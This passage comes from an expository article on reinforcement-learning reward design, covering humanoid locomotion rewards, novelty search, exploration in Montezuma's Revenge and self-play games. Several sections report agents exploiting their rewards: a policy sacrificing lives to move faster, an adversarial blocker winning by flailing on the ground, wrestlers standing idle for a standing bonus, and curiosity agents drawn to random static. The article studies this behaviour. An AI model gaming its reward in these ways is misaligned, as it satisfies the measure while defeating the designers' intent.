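| Waist away from its default pose | −1.0 | Walking needs little twisting or bending at the waist |
| Hips turned or spread from their default pose | −1.0 | The legs should swing mainly forwards and backwards |
| Contact by any part except the ankles | −1.0 | Only the feet should touch the ground |

The pose term restrains the arms most. If the robot waves two shoulder joints that are on average one radian (57 degrees) from their default position, the pose term subtracts 0.2 from the reward per step. If the waving takes 100 watts of mechanical power, the energy term subtracts 0.002. The possible gain is also small. A robot that is 0.1 metres per second too slow already receives 96% of the reward for speed, so waving that made up the whole difference would add only 0.04. Heess and colleagues rewarded any extra speed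 up to the cutoff, and their reward did not specify a preferred arm position.

With these weights, the robot stops waving mainly because the designers specified where its arms should be, and only slightly because waving wastes energy. The pose term also penalizes the normal arm swing of a walking person. When the operator tells the robot to stand still, the weights for the pose term, the waist, the hips and changes in commands all double.

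### Changing the habits instead of the reward

Choi and colleagues used this reward for every robot they compared. Their method changes the conditions early in training, when habits form. It tilts gravity by 5 degrees, as if the robot were walking down a gentle slope, and adds temporary rewards, including a penalty for the energy that the motors put into the movement. The idea comes from simple mechanical walkers that can go downhill without motors. A little over halfway through training, the tilt and temporary rewards are gone, and the robot continues on level ground with only the 14 terms in the table.

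In simulation, robots that had this early help used 6.8% to 15.2% less mechanical energy over the same distance, depending on speed, averaged over five random seeds. They followed speed commands as well as the other robots did. Both groups finished training with the same reward and physics, so the difference must come from what they had learned earlier. The kind of early habits that put the half-cheetah on its back can evidently also help a designer. The tilt has to be modest and temporary, because robots did worse when it was too steep or when it stayed throughout training.

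### Human motion as a reward for style

A designer who can't describe good movement in formulas can use recordings of people instead. In a common method, which Choi and colleagues also tested, a second network called a discriminator learns to tell short pieces of recorded human motion from pieces of the robot's motion. Its score D should be near 1 for a person and near −1 for the robot. The robot then receives

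style reward = max(0, 1 − ¼(D − 1)²)

The robot gets the full style reward of 1 when the discriminator scores a movement at 1, 0.75 when the score is 0, and nothing when it is −1. The discriminator can easily tell flailing arms from a person's, so flailing gets little reward. Choi and colleagues used 127 recordings of walking, adapted to the robot's body, and gave the style reward a weight of 0.1 and the rest of the reward 0.9.

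This reward is also based on an assumption, that a robot should move like a person even though its weight and motors are different. On its own, the style reward made Choi and colleagues' robots more economical on average, but they followed commands less accurately and more often failed to start moving. Adding the early tilt largely fixed these problems. On a physical robot with the style reward, the tilt reduced the energy used to walk forward by 16.3%. Without the style reward, the reduction was 4.5%, which was within the normal variation between trials.

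### Whether moving arms help

People swing their arms when they walk, so perhaps the humanoid's arm movement has a purpose. A leg that swings forward twists the body around its vertical axis, and the opposite arm can cancel the twist. Otherwise the foot on the ground has to resist it and may slip. *Human-like arm swing strategies in ES–SAC humanoid gait* (Ayyıldız and Polat, 2026) cites measurements of people walking by Collins and colleagues. Holding the arms still took about 12% more energy than swinging them normally and increased the twisting force at the foot by about 63%. Swinging each arm together with the leg on the same side took up to 26% more energy.

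In *Learning Humanoid Arm Motion via Centroidal Momentum Regularized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Jeon and Kim (2025) turned this idea into a reward. They trained separate policies for the arms and legs of a humanoid robot whose arms make up 23% of its weight. The arm policy earned reward for keeping the body's angular momentum, a measure of how much it is rotating, close to what the commanded movement required, and for damping any tendency to tip. The robot learned to swing its arms opposite to its legs without being given a recording or formula for that pattern.

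Over ten steps of walking, this arm swing produced a smaller peak twisting force at the foot than fixed arms did. The robot also recovered from a roughly 23% wider range of sudden pushes. But a third version, which could move its arms and had no reward for controlling angular momentum, had the highest twisting forces. Ten steps are a small sample, but the result suggests that an agent won't necessarily find a helpful arm swing just because its arms are free to move.

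Ayyıldız and Polat compared three arm patterns in a simpler simulated humanoid, with five random seeds for each. The table gives the results on flat ground.

| Arm movement | Forward speed (m/s) | Mechanical energy per metre (J) | Torque relative to speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each arm opposite to the leg on its side | 1.54 | 546 | 210 |
| Each arm together with the leg on its side | 1.62 | 557 | 190 |
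| Fixed | 1.01 | 534 | 196 |

The agents with fixed arms ran slower, but the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from the arms themselves. Only the agents with moving arms could earn an extra reward for coordination, which was based on the product of each shoulder's angle and a hip's angle. Larger hip angles increase this product, so the reward may also have encouraged longer strides. It could reach 1.5 per step, compared with about 3 for running at 1.5 metres per second.

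The two moving patterns are easier to compare. The pattern that people find most tiring was 5% faster than the human one and needed less torque for its speed, though slightly more energy per metre. A reward for forward speed could therefore favour arm movements that look wrong to a person. A second possible explanation for the flailing in the 2017 video is that it made the humanoid a little faster. Locking the arms, retraining with the same reward and comparing the speeds would test this directly.

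How useful the arms are also depends on the ground. In *T-GMP*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) recorded people on different terrains and gave a humanoid a style reward that changed with the ground ahead. The robot swings its arms normally on flat ground and holds them out to the sides on narrow beams. In simulation it crossed beams in 96.9% of attempts, compared with 86.7% for a robot with a single style reward for all terrains and 79.7% for one with no style reward. On descending stairs, the robot with the single style reward succeeded slightly less often than the one with none, 82.6% against 85.6%.

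Guo and colleagues credit most of the improvement on beams to the outstretched arms. Under the reward weights in Choi and colleagues' table, a robot would lose 0.3 reward per step for holding both arms out at 1.5 radians from their default position, whether it was on a beam or a flat floor.

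## A misleading maze and Montezuma's Revenge: rewarding novelty instead of progress

A reward for progress can keep an agent from reaching its goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, built a maze that simulated robots almost never solved when rewarded for getting close to the goal, but almost always solved when rewarded for ending up somewhere new. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent instead lacks guidance, because the first reward comes only after dozens of correct decisions. Rewarding novelty helped there too, although the highest scores come from methods that use novelty to decide where to search, not as a reward.

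### Dead ends beside the goal

The maze robot has six sensors that measure the distance to the nearest wall and four that show roughly which way the goal lies. A small neural network converts the readings into a turning command and a driving command. Lehman and Stanley trained the network by simulated evolution. Their program keeps a population of 250 networks, tests each one in the maze once, and lets the highest-scoring ones reproduce with small random changes.

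The usual score, called fitness, was

f = b − d

where d is the robot's distance from the goal when time runs out and b is a constant that keeps the score positive. Fitness grades every failure, so it guides the search in the way a dense reward does. In the harder of two mazes, several dead ends lead towards the goal. Suppose b is 300. A robot that stops in a dead end 30 units from the goal scores 270, while a robot that has found the right corridor but is still 120 units away scores 180. Evolution keeps the robot in the dead end and discards the other.

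The novelty score leaves out the goal and compares each robot with earlier ones:

novelty = average squared distance to the k nearest places where other robots stopped

The comparison covers the current population and an archive of stopping places that were unusual when a robot first reached them. A robot scores 4 if its nearest neighbours all stopped about 2 units away and 1,600 if they stopped 40 units away, whether or not it is any closer to the goal.

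Novelty solved the hard maze in 39 of 40 runs, each with up to 250,000 attempts. Fitness solved it in three runs (a later passage in the paper says four), and choosing parents at random solved it in four, so rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than no guidance. In the easier maze, both novelty and fitness succeeded in every run, but novelty needed about a third as many attempts. Once earlier robots have filled the dead ends, stopping there earns almost no reward. To reach new places, a network has to steer around walls, which it also has to do to reach the goal.

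Lehman and Stanley's second test used a two-legged robot whose network could sense only whether each foot touched the ground. Fitness was the square of the distance the robot travelled in 15 seconds. The novelty score compared its position at every second with those of earlier robots, so a new way of falling counted as much as a new way of walking. Over 50 runs, robots selected for novelty travelled 4.04 metres on average and 13.7 at best, while those selected for fitness travelled 2.88 on average and 6.8 at best. More than 40% of the fitness runs settled on robots that took fewer than four steps, a local optimum like the half-cheetah's. The comparison is not quite even, because the novelty score used 15 positions per attempt and fitness only one. Lehman and Stanley reply that fitness could not have used the other positions without favouring a particular style of walking.

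Novelty search does not specifically reward improving a solution once it has found one. Lehman and Stanley describe a replication of the maze experiment in which rewarding novelty alone found solutions fastest, but rewarding both novelty and fitness found more exact ones.

### Seventy decisions to the first key

The first level of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari 2600 game, has 24 rooms. To earn the first reward, the character must climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole, jump to a platform, climb down another ladder, walk left, jump over an enemy and climb a third ladder to a key (*Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning*, 2017). Walking off a platform or touching the enemy is fatal. The agent chooses among 18 actions every four frames. Reaching the key takes about 70 decisions, according to Lintunen and Machado's *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026).

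Random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps, according to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018). If only one sequence of 70 actions worked, a random attempt would succeed about once in 10⁸⁸ tries, but many sequences work because the character can pause or take a detour. Half a million steps is also the average for a chain of 18 two-way choices like the one in the first section. If the next reward is equally hard to reach and every mistake sends the character back to the start, reaching both rewards is like completing a chain of 36 choices, which takes an average of 137 billion steps.

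Random play should find the key at least 100 times in 200 million frames, but deep Q-learning (DQN) still scored 0 after that much training. *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that A3C, another early deep-learning algorithm, also consistently scored 0 after more than 200 million frames. This is likely because the agents increasingly follow networks that have learned nothing useful instead of playing at random, so they may repeat the same mistakes. The trained A3C agent usually died almost immediately.

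*Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016) points out that a person's successive actions are strongly related even before the person knows how to play. Correlated noise helped the underpowered car for a similar reason, but reaching the key requires several different movements in the right order. The researchers who tested A3C got further by rewarding the agent for following a series of written instructions. The agent then consistently left the first room and averaged 400 points until the instructions ran out.

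### Counting visits to screens that rarely repeat

Instead of describing the route, a designer can pay a bonus for states the agent has rarely visited:

bonus = β / √N(s)

Here N(s) is the number of visits to state s so far, and β sets the size of the bonus. The error in an average of N noisy observations shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the bonus reflects how much the agent still has to learn about the state. It fades with repeated visits and eventually leaves only the game's own reward. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof that no bonus that shrinks as fast as 1/N can guarantee nearly optimal behaviour, because the agent explores too little.

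Counting works only if the agent can recognise a state it has visited before. In a video game, almost every screen differs from all the earlier ones by at least a few pixels, so almost every count is zero. Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with an estimate from a model that assigns each screen a probability. Let ρ be the probability before the model trains on the current screen, and ρ′ the probability after it has done so once. The estimated count, or pseudo-count, is

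N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If a screen accounts for 2 of the 100 seen so far, and the model only counts screens, then ρ = 2/100 and ρ′ = 3/101, and the formula gives 2. A model that also recognises similarities between screens can give a screen a pseudo-count above zero the first time it appears. Bellemare and colleagues tested this on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side grew with the number of crossings, even though the cars were in different positions each time.

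The bonus was 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), which is 0.5 for an entirely new screen, about 0.05 after one visit and 0.005 after 100. Within 50 million frames, a DQN agent with this bonus learned to travel consistently through 15 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge. By 100 million frames, one run was consistently scoring 6,600 points.

### Prediction error as a sign of novelty

Random network distillation, a method from 2018, replaces the probability model with two neural networks. One has random weights that never change, and it turns each screen s into a list of numbers, f(s). The other trains on the screens the agent meets and tries to produce the same list. Its error is the bonus:

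bonus = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

where f̂(s) is the second network's attempt. The error is small for screens like those it has trained on and usually large for unfamiliar ones. The numbers in the list have no meaning, and their only purpose is to give the second network something to predict.

*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) lists a score of 8,152 for this method on Montezuma's Revenge. The score comes from a version of the game with "sticky actions", in which the previous action repeats a quarter of the time, so an agent can't succeed by memorising one sequence of moves. BYOL-Hindsight, a later method that also rewards novelty, scored about 14,500.

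These bonuses reward an agent for reaching a new place, but it still has to learn how to get back there. Meanwhile the bonus shrinks, so the agent may stop returning to a promising room before it can reach the room reliably. Mhammedi and Cohan argue that retraining a policy to follow a constantly changing reward is an inefficient way to explore.

### Returning before exploring

Go-Explore, the method in *First return, then explore* (2020), avoids this problem by keeping a record of the places it has reached. In its basic form it works as follows:

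1. Save a copy of the game for each distinct place, grouping similar screens together.
2. Choose a promising place and restore the game from the saved copy.
3. Explore from there and add any new places to the record.
4. After the search has found a high-scoring route, train a policy to follow it.

In the chain of 20 two-way choices, random exploration took about two million steps. An agent that can return to the farthest point it has reached needs two tries per choice on average, or 40 steps in total, plus whatever it takes to restore the game.

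The route alone isn't enough, because it may fail when the game varies. Training therefore uses the route found by the search as a curriculum. The agent starts near the end of the route, where the next reward is only a few steps away. When it succeeds from there, the starting point moves earlier, until the agent can play from the beginning.

Go-Explore scored 43,791 with no game-specific knowledge, and it explored without sticky actions. *First return, then explore* also reports scores well above the human record of 1.2 million, presumably from versions that did use such knowledge. The researchers first had to fix a software bug that treated any score above a million as a large negative reward. In one version of Go-Explore, a policy plays its way back to the saved place instead of restoring a copy of the game. Because losing a life carries no penalty, this policy learned to sacrifice lives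 to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance faster. The researchers stopped this by ending the episode at the first death.

Mhammedi and Cohan's own method, from 2026, moves many copies of the game forward at once with mostly random actions. When some copies die, the program replaces them with the survivor that has the highest score. If several survivors are tied, it picks the one whose screen has the largest random-network error. The method therefore uses novelty to choose where to continue the search, but it doesn't train an agent to maximise novelty. Exploration failed when the researchers removed this use of novelty. Policies trained to follow the routes found by the search reached a mean score of 196,312, with sticky actions throughout.

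### Where the game stands

The scores come from agents that were allowed to do different things, so a ranking can mislead.

| Agent | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0 | One copy of the game, 200 million frames |
| DreamerV3 (2025) | 2,524 | Several copies at once, 200 million frames |
| Human reference | 4,753 | |
| Wayfarer (2026) | 5,108 | One copy, 200 million frames, sticky actions |
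| Random network distillation | 8,152 | Sticky actions |
| Go-Explore, no game knowledge | 43,791 | Restores saved games, explores without sticky actions |
| Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) | 196,312 | Restores saved games, sticky actions |

Restoring a saved game is easy in a simulator but usually impractical for a physical robot. Exploration remains difficult for agents that can't do it. Lintunen and Machado's agent, Wayfarer, beats the human reference on its median run, but its mean over five runs is only 4,187. In Pitfall!, another game with very rare rewards, neither Wayfarer nor the agents they compared it with scored above zero, while Mhammedi and Cohan's method scored about 102,000.

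Wayfarer explores by learning ten short skills. It looks for features of the screen, u, that change slowly during play, because these tend to distinguish regions that are hard to travel between. One skill earns u(x′) − u(x) for moving from screen x to screen x′, and another earns the negative of that. This reward has the form of undiscounted potential-based shaping, but it is the skill's entire reward. A skill runs for five decisions on average, so a few choices of skill can bring the character to the first key. In tests on ten hard games over 100 million frames, the skills raised the median score relative to human play to about two and a half times the agent's score without them.

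### A screen of static

A reward for prediction error has a flaw often called the noisy-TV problem. It can appear in a maze with a screen of static on one wall, where each pixel is black (0) or white (1) at random. The best prediction for every pixel is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 however long the predictor trains. In the corridors, the error falls towards zero as the predictor learns them. An agent that has explored the maze therefore earns the most reward by standing in front of the screen.

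A visit count has the same weakness if it treats every pattern of static as a new state. Random network distillation trains the second network to copy a fixed function, so in principle it could learn the correct output for any picture. But static hardly ever produces the same picture twice, and Mhammedi and Cohan acknowledge that the method can keep rating random observations as new.

Lintunen and Machado found a milder version of the problem in Freeway. When Wayfarer learned its features directly from the screen, the slowest-changing one followed the two slowest cars. A skill based on that feature would earn reward for traffic that the chicken can't influence. They corrected this by also training the network to infer, from two screens a few steps apart, which action the agent had taken after the earlier one. Because the cars don't help with that task, the slowest feature then followed the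 chicken's height on the screen. This remedy might not work on a screen that the agent could control, such as a television with a remote, because the picture would then reveal something about the agent's actions.

### Robots that learned to sit down

In *Is Curiosity All You Need?* (Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues, 2021), two simulated robots received reward only for prediction error. A network predicted the robot's next state from its current state and action, and the robot received more reward the worse the prediction was. The humanoid's episode ended early if it fell.

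The humanoid spent about 2,000 episodes learning to balance. It then stumbled backwards and forwards, and after about 30,000 episodes it began to swing its arms to take bigger steps. Nearly 10,000 episodes later, it stood on one foot with the other leg stretched out, using its arms as a counterweight. It also learned to catch itself when falling backwards, which led to sitting down and, later, to leaping backwards safely. Unlike Heess and colleagues' humanoid, which waved its arms while earning reward for forward speed, this one swung its arms without any reward for speed or arm movement.

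The other robot was an arm with two cubes in a bin. It pushed the cubes up the bin's sloping walls, and after about 25,000 episodes it could lift one without using the slope. Later it carried cubes out of the workspace and balanced them on their edges and corners. Liu and colleagues' single-goal arm had also seemed to play with its block, but its skills built towards its goal. With the two cubes, once the network could predict the result of a movement, that movement earned little reward, and the policy drifted towards something else. These movements therefore differ from both early random noise and lasting habits.

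To keep the skills from disappearing, Groth and colleagues saved a copy of the policy every 100 episodes. They then trained a new policy to lift the red cube using five saved copies from the same stage of training. With copies from episodes 10,000 to 30,000, it learned about as well as an agent with hand-designed rewards for reaching and moving the cube. But the curiosity reward gave the robot no incentive to preserve its best behaviour, and the researchers still had to define the lifting task.

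### Who decides what counts as new

A search for novelty still depends on its designer, who has to choose the features that make two states different. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that this choice biases the search. They measured where the maze robot stopped, which suits a task whose goal is a place. They also tried other measures on the hard maze.

| What novelty compares | Result |
|---|---|
| Final position | Solved in 39 of 40 runs, in about 35,000 attempts on average |
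| 200 positions along the route | No significant loss of performance |
| Final square on a 4 × 4 grid | About 117,000 attempts on average |
| Distance from the goal | Solved in 11 of 40 runs |

Novelty search worked with both very crude and very detailed descriptions of the robot's position. It did much worse when the description was the robot's distance from the goal, which doesn't distinguish a robot in a dead end from one equally far away on the right route. Even so, rewarding new distances worked better than rewarding short ones. The designer's choice of features therefore matters, but novelty search can succeed with a description far too vague to show the route to the goal.

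In Groth and colleagues' experiment, 48 of the 72 numbers in the arm's state described the cubes. Moving a cube could therefore produce prediction errors in many numbers at once, which probably helps explain why the arm interacted with the cubes so much. The designers also influenced the humanoid's balancing by ending an episode if its hips tilted more than 15 degrees from upright. Because the curiosity reward is never negative, a longer episode could only add to the total. The humanoid could sit down without exceeding the tilt limit, so sitting didn't end the episode.

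Using raw pixels removes some of these choices but leaves the agent more exposed to static and traffic. Wayfarer's remedy adds the assumption that the important differences are the ones the agent can control. Go-Explore needs a rule for grouping screens. Mhammedi and Cohan avoid that rule, but they decide which events count as death, and in Pitfall! they include touching a rolling barrel.

The environment can also help novelty search by limiting where a robot can go. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so that a robot could wander into unlimited empty space. Every stopping place there was new, but the robot learned nothing about the maze by reaching it. Novelty search then found the goal in only 5 of 100 runs, and fitness-based search found it in 2.

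## Simulated wrestlers, and whether guidance should come before or after the bare goal

A designer who distrusts guidance can still use it for part of the training. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, first rewarded simulated wrestlers for standing and moving, then gradually removed this reward until they were rewarded only for winning. Two later studies started with the bare goal and added guidance afterwards, and they report that this order works better.

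### Four games and a fading reward

Bansal and colleagues built four two-player games. They used two bodies, a humanoid with 17 motorised joints and a four-legged "ant" with 8. At the end of each game, the winner receives a reward of 1,000 and the loser receives −1,000. The table lists the rules and the dense reward that humanoids received early in training.

| Game | Result that counts | Early reward |
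|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal | The first to reach the opposite side wins; if neither does, both get −1,000 | Forward speed, minus distance to the goal |
| You Shall Not Pass | A runner has to get past a blocker, who earns 1,000 for stopping the runner and staying upright, or 0 if it has fallen | Runner: as above. Blocker: the runner's distance from the goal |
| Sumo | A player wins by knocking the other down or out of the ring; a draw gives both −1,000 | Minus distance from the centre of the ring |
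| Kick and Defend | A kicker tries to score past a goalkeeper | Kicker: forward speed, minus the distances from kicker to ball and from ball to goal. Goalkeeper: the ball's distance from the goal |

In every game, the early reward also includes 5 for each step the humanoid is standing, −5 for each step it isn't, and small penalties for effort and hard impacts. The goalkeeper earns the 5 only in front of the goal area. Bansal and colleagues adapted these terms from earlier work on walking and did not tune the weights.

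The reward at each step is

r = α × (early reward) + (1 − α) × (result of the game, on the last step only)

The weight α falls linearly to 0 over the first 500 rounds of training, or 1,000 for Kick and Defend, which is typically 10% to 15% of the training. Halfway through the fade, a sumo wrestler earns 2.5 per step for standing and 500 for winning. By the end, standing earns no reward of its own and matters only if it helps the wrestler win.

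The humanoids learned to knock each other over with their heads, and one learned to step aside at the edge of the ring when its opponent charged. Runners learned to duck under a blocker's raised arm, and kickers learned to feint quickly to the left and right. Neither reward had a term for any of these moves. The wrestlers' balance was also useful outside the ring. In the weakest of five simulated winds, a sumo humanoid stayed up for 372 steps on average, compared with 179 for one that had only learned to walk.

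Not every game rewarded only the bare goal. A successful goalkeeper earned an extra reward of 500 for touching the ball and another 500 for still standing at the end, because Bansal and colleagues found that this made its saves look more realistic.

### When the guidance stays

To test the fade, Bansal and colleagues trained other agents on the sum of both rewards throughout. In sumo and in Kick and Defend, agents trained with the fade clearly beat them over sets of 800 games. The sumo wrestlers trained without the fade learned only to stand and move to the centre. The goalkeeper stood up well but didn't defend, and the kicker carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it, so a goalkeeper trained with the fade could easily stop it.

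The size of the standing reward probably explains why the wrestlers are passive. Suppose a bout lasts at most 500 steps, and a real fight between equals is over by step 100. The table shows the average total reward without the smaller terms.

| | Result only | Result plus 5 per step for standing |
|---|---|---|
| Fight, with an even chance of winning | 0 | 500 |
| Both stand still until time runs out | −1,000 | 1,500 |

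Fighting is better than a draw when only the result is rewarded, but the permanent bonus makes standing still better, because each wrestler loses 400 steps of standing reward in a fight. Discounting narrows both differences but doesn't change which choice is better in either case.

Bansal and colleagues also say that the agents could not discover how to win without the early reward. They give no data for this, so the evidence for removing the guidance is much stronger than the evidence for starting with it.

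### Why an equal opponent makes winning learnable

A win-or-lose reward is binary but not necessarily sparse. In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself. If the game is symmetrical and always has a winner, each copy wins half the time, whether both are beginners or experts. The opponent improves along with the agent, so the difficulty rises without anyone designing the increase, whereas Heess and colleagues arranged their hurdles by height.

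The success rate determines how much an agent can learn from such a reward. Let a win pay 1 and a loss 0, and let p be the chance of winning. The average reward is p, so a win exceeds it by 1 − p and a loss falls short by p. The variance, or average squared deviation, is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

This is largest at p = ½. It is zero when the agent always wins or always loses, the two cases in which the update rule in the first section leaves the weights unchanged.

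Suppose a new habit raises the chance of winning by a tenth, from 50% to 55% or from 1% to 1.1%. The last column gives the number of games needed with the habit, and the same number without it, for the difference in win rates to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a real effect from chance.

| Chance of winning | p(1 − p) | Games needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 800 |
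| 10% | 0.09 | 7,200 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 79,200 |
| 0.1% | 0.000999 | 799,200 |

*No Regrets* (2024) defines the learnability of a level as p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate, and recommends training on levels that the agent solves sometimes but not always. The proof that this choice gives the greatest expected improvement covers only simple cases, and *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) describes the proof's assumptions as strong.

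Self-play doesn't help if neither player can win. In Run to Goal, two untrained humanoids both fall over and both get −1,000. In sumo, a player who falls before being touched causes a tie, which also gives both −1,000. Because every attempt earns the same reward, the agents learn nothing. The shaped reward given early in training teaches them enough for one of them to win.

The choice of opponent still matters after that. When agents always faced the latest version of their opponent, one side often pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. Bansal and colleagues therefore drew opponents from older versions as well. For humanoid sumo, drawing from the most recent half of training worked best, with an average win rate of 63% against agents trained in other ways. Drawing from the whole of training gave 35%, and using only the latest version gave 25%. Humanoids from early in training fall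 over within a few steps, so p is close to 1 against them and the agent learns little. Ants from early in training are still hard to push out of a small ring, and for ants, drawing from the whole of training worked best.

### Go from the result alone

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, had no early reward. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how the program began with random moves and received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Every finished game has a winner, however badly both sides played, so the program could learn even from its first random games.

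It also learned from more than the result. Before each move, the program ran 1,600 simulated continuations, which usually identified a better move than its network would have picked. The network, which outputs move probabilities p and an estimate v of who will win, trained to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p + (a small penalty on large weights)

Here z is the result of the game and π gives the move probabilities that the search recommends. The first term improves the network's estimate of the winner, and the second brings its move choices closer to those of the search. The network therefore had a target for every move without anyone specifying what a good move looks like. The search requires an exact simulator of the game, which the rules of Go provide.

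After three hours, AlphaGo Zero played like a beginner, greedily capturing stones. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after three days and 4.9 million games it beat that version 100–0. A network trained to predict expert moves played better at first and remained better at predicting them, but AlphaGo Zero defeated it within a day. DeepMind (2017) also notes that AlphaGo Zero saw only the stones on the board, while earlier versions received some hand-made features.

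### Dota 2 with hand-weighted rewards

OpenAI Five learned the video game Dota 2 by self-play as well, but with a detailed reward. Two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base, and a game takes about 20,000 decisions. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wrote the reward at the start of the project from team members' familiarity with the game, and changed it little afterwards. These are its main terms:

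| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 |
| Gaining a unit of gold | 0.006 |
| Gaining a unit of experience | 0.002 |
| Losing all of a hero's health | about −2 |
| Dying | −1 |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 |
| Each second in the wrong part of the map | −0.15 |

Killing an enemy carries a penalty because a kill also brings so much gold and experience that the designers had to reduce its total value. A barracks has a larger listed reward than victory, but all rewards except the one for winning are multiplied by 0.6 every ten minutes, so after 45 minutes a barracks is worth 0.6 and winning is still worth 5.

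Berner and colleagues also subtract the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward, so if both teams gather gold equally fast, neither gains any reward. The same rule would have removed the sumo wrestlers' incentive to stand still, since two standing humanoids would each receive 5 − 5 = 0. Berner and colleagues modelled the reward loosely on potential-based shaping, but they say its guarantee doesn't apply. For example, heroes keep the reward for gold they later lose.

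One part of the guidance did fade. Early on, each hero kept most of the reward earned by its own actions, and by the end the five heroes shared all rewards equally. Individual rewards gave each hero a clearer signal while it was learning to fight.

In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0. In a smaller experiment, agents trained with only the win-or-lose reward learned much more slowly but reached a skill rating of 155. For comparison, a hand-written program that can beat beginners rates about 105, and the version that beat the champions rated 254. The agents trained with only the win-or-lose reward were weak early in the game but had learned to coordinate fights later on. Agents therefore didn't need the detailed reward to learn to play fairly well, but the experiment was too small to show whether the win-or-lose reward alone could have produced a champion.

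Researchers who train humanoid robots to box also keep some guidance. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) gives simulated robots a reward of 30 for a win and −30 for a loss, along with several shaped terms. *RoboStriker* (2026) found that robots learning to box by controlling their joints directly lost their balance before they could develop any tactics. Its robots instead learned to imitate set boxing movements first, then competed by choosing among similar movements, and the trained policies also ran on real robots. An earlier version of *RoboStriker* kept the warm-up reward during the fights and added terms for knockdowns and for the force of blows landed minus the force of blows received.

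### Winning without standing up

A bare win-or-lose reward can produce flailing too. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained new opponents against finished agents from Bansal and colleagues' games. These opponents were rewarded only for the result, with no early phase of guidance. In You Shall Not Pass, the new blocker never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground and won 86% of games, compared with 47% for the normal blocker. This was possible partly because Gleave and colleagues counted any failure by the runner as a win for the blocker, even if the blocker had fallen.

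The blocker's movements look like early trial and error, but a trained policy produces them and they earn reward. They work by affecting what the runner observes. When Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games. Moving at random wasn't enough, since a blocker that did so won less than 1% of games.

The result also qualifies the claim that agents need a dense reward first. The new blocker learned in 20 million steps, less than 3% of the runner's training, even though random movement almost never won. But it faced a fixed opponent with a weakness, which is easier than learning alongside another beginner.

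### The bare goal first

Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Significance of Toddler-Inspired Reward Transition in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, used the opposite order, which they based on child development. Toddlers explore freely before they pursue particular goals, so the agents first received a reward only at the goal and later got guidance as well. Park, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From Sparse to Dense*, extended the work to two mazes built in Minecraft.

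The guidance was potential-based shaping, with a potential equal to the size of the space minus the agent's distance from the goal. The researchers switched rewards after about a twelfth, a sixth or a quarter of training. They compared this with the reverse order, with each reward alone, and with rewards for novelty. The table gives the best of the three switching times for each order. The arm's figures are success percentages, and the other tasks have their own scales.

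| Task | Goal first, guidance later | Guidance first, goal only later | Guidance throughout | Goal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm reaching a target | 94 | 0 | 64 | 0 |
| Cart and pole moving to a target | 14.6 | 1.6 | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 169 | 142 | 140 | 143 |
| Cross-shaped maze, first goal | 81.9 | 64.0 | 67.3 | 64.9 |
| Playroom maze | 25.8 | 17.6 | 18.9 | 17.5 |

Starting with the bare goal gave the best result in every row, but the margin depends on when the switch happens. With the two earlier switches, the arm succeeded in about 66% of attempts, hardly more than with guidance throughout. In the landing task, the middle switching time gave a score of 63, with a spread of 161 between runs. Each order was tried with three switching times, and choosing the best after seeing the results favours both orders over the single rewards, which had only one chance. That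 choice doesn't explain the gap between the two orders, since both had three chances.

Park and colleagues attribute the advantage to free early exploration. They compare it to Edward Tolman's experiments, in which rats that had wandered through a maze without food later outperformed rats that had been fed at the goal from the start. In the playroom maze, agents that began with the bare goal took more varied routes than agents with constant guidance, whose routes were more direct and angular.

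The early phase can't have taught the arm much about reaching the target, because arms trained with only the goal reward never succeeded. But it could provide varied experience. The arm's learning algorithm, SAC, encourages random actions, and without any other reward, little counteracted this. The recorded movements stay in the replay buffer after the switch. The early phase may also have left the network with better starting weights, as Park and colleagues suggest. Resetting the network at the switch while keeping the recordings would distinguish between the two explanations.

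Park and colleagues also argue that the switch leads to "wide minima", meaning solutions that still work after small changes to the network's weights. The arm results don't support this well, because the arms that never succeeded scored better on the measure of width than the ones that succeeded 94% of the time. They attribute this to networks that had stopped learning, but if so, the measure isn't enough by itself to identify good policies.

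### Whether the results conflict

The two groups removed different kinds of guidance. The wrestlers' early reward changes which policy is best, because standing in the middle of the ring can earn more than fighting, so that reward had to be removed at some point. Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, so removing it takes away useful guidance without correcting anything.

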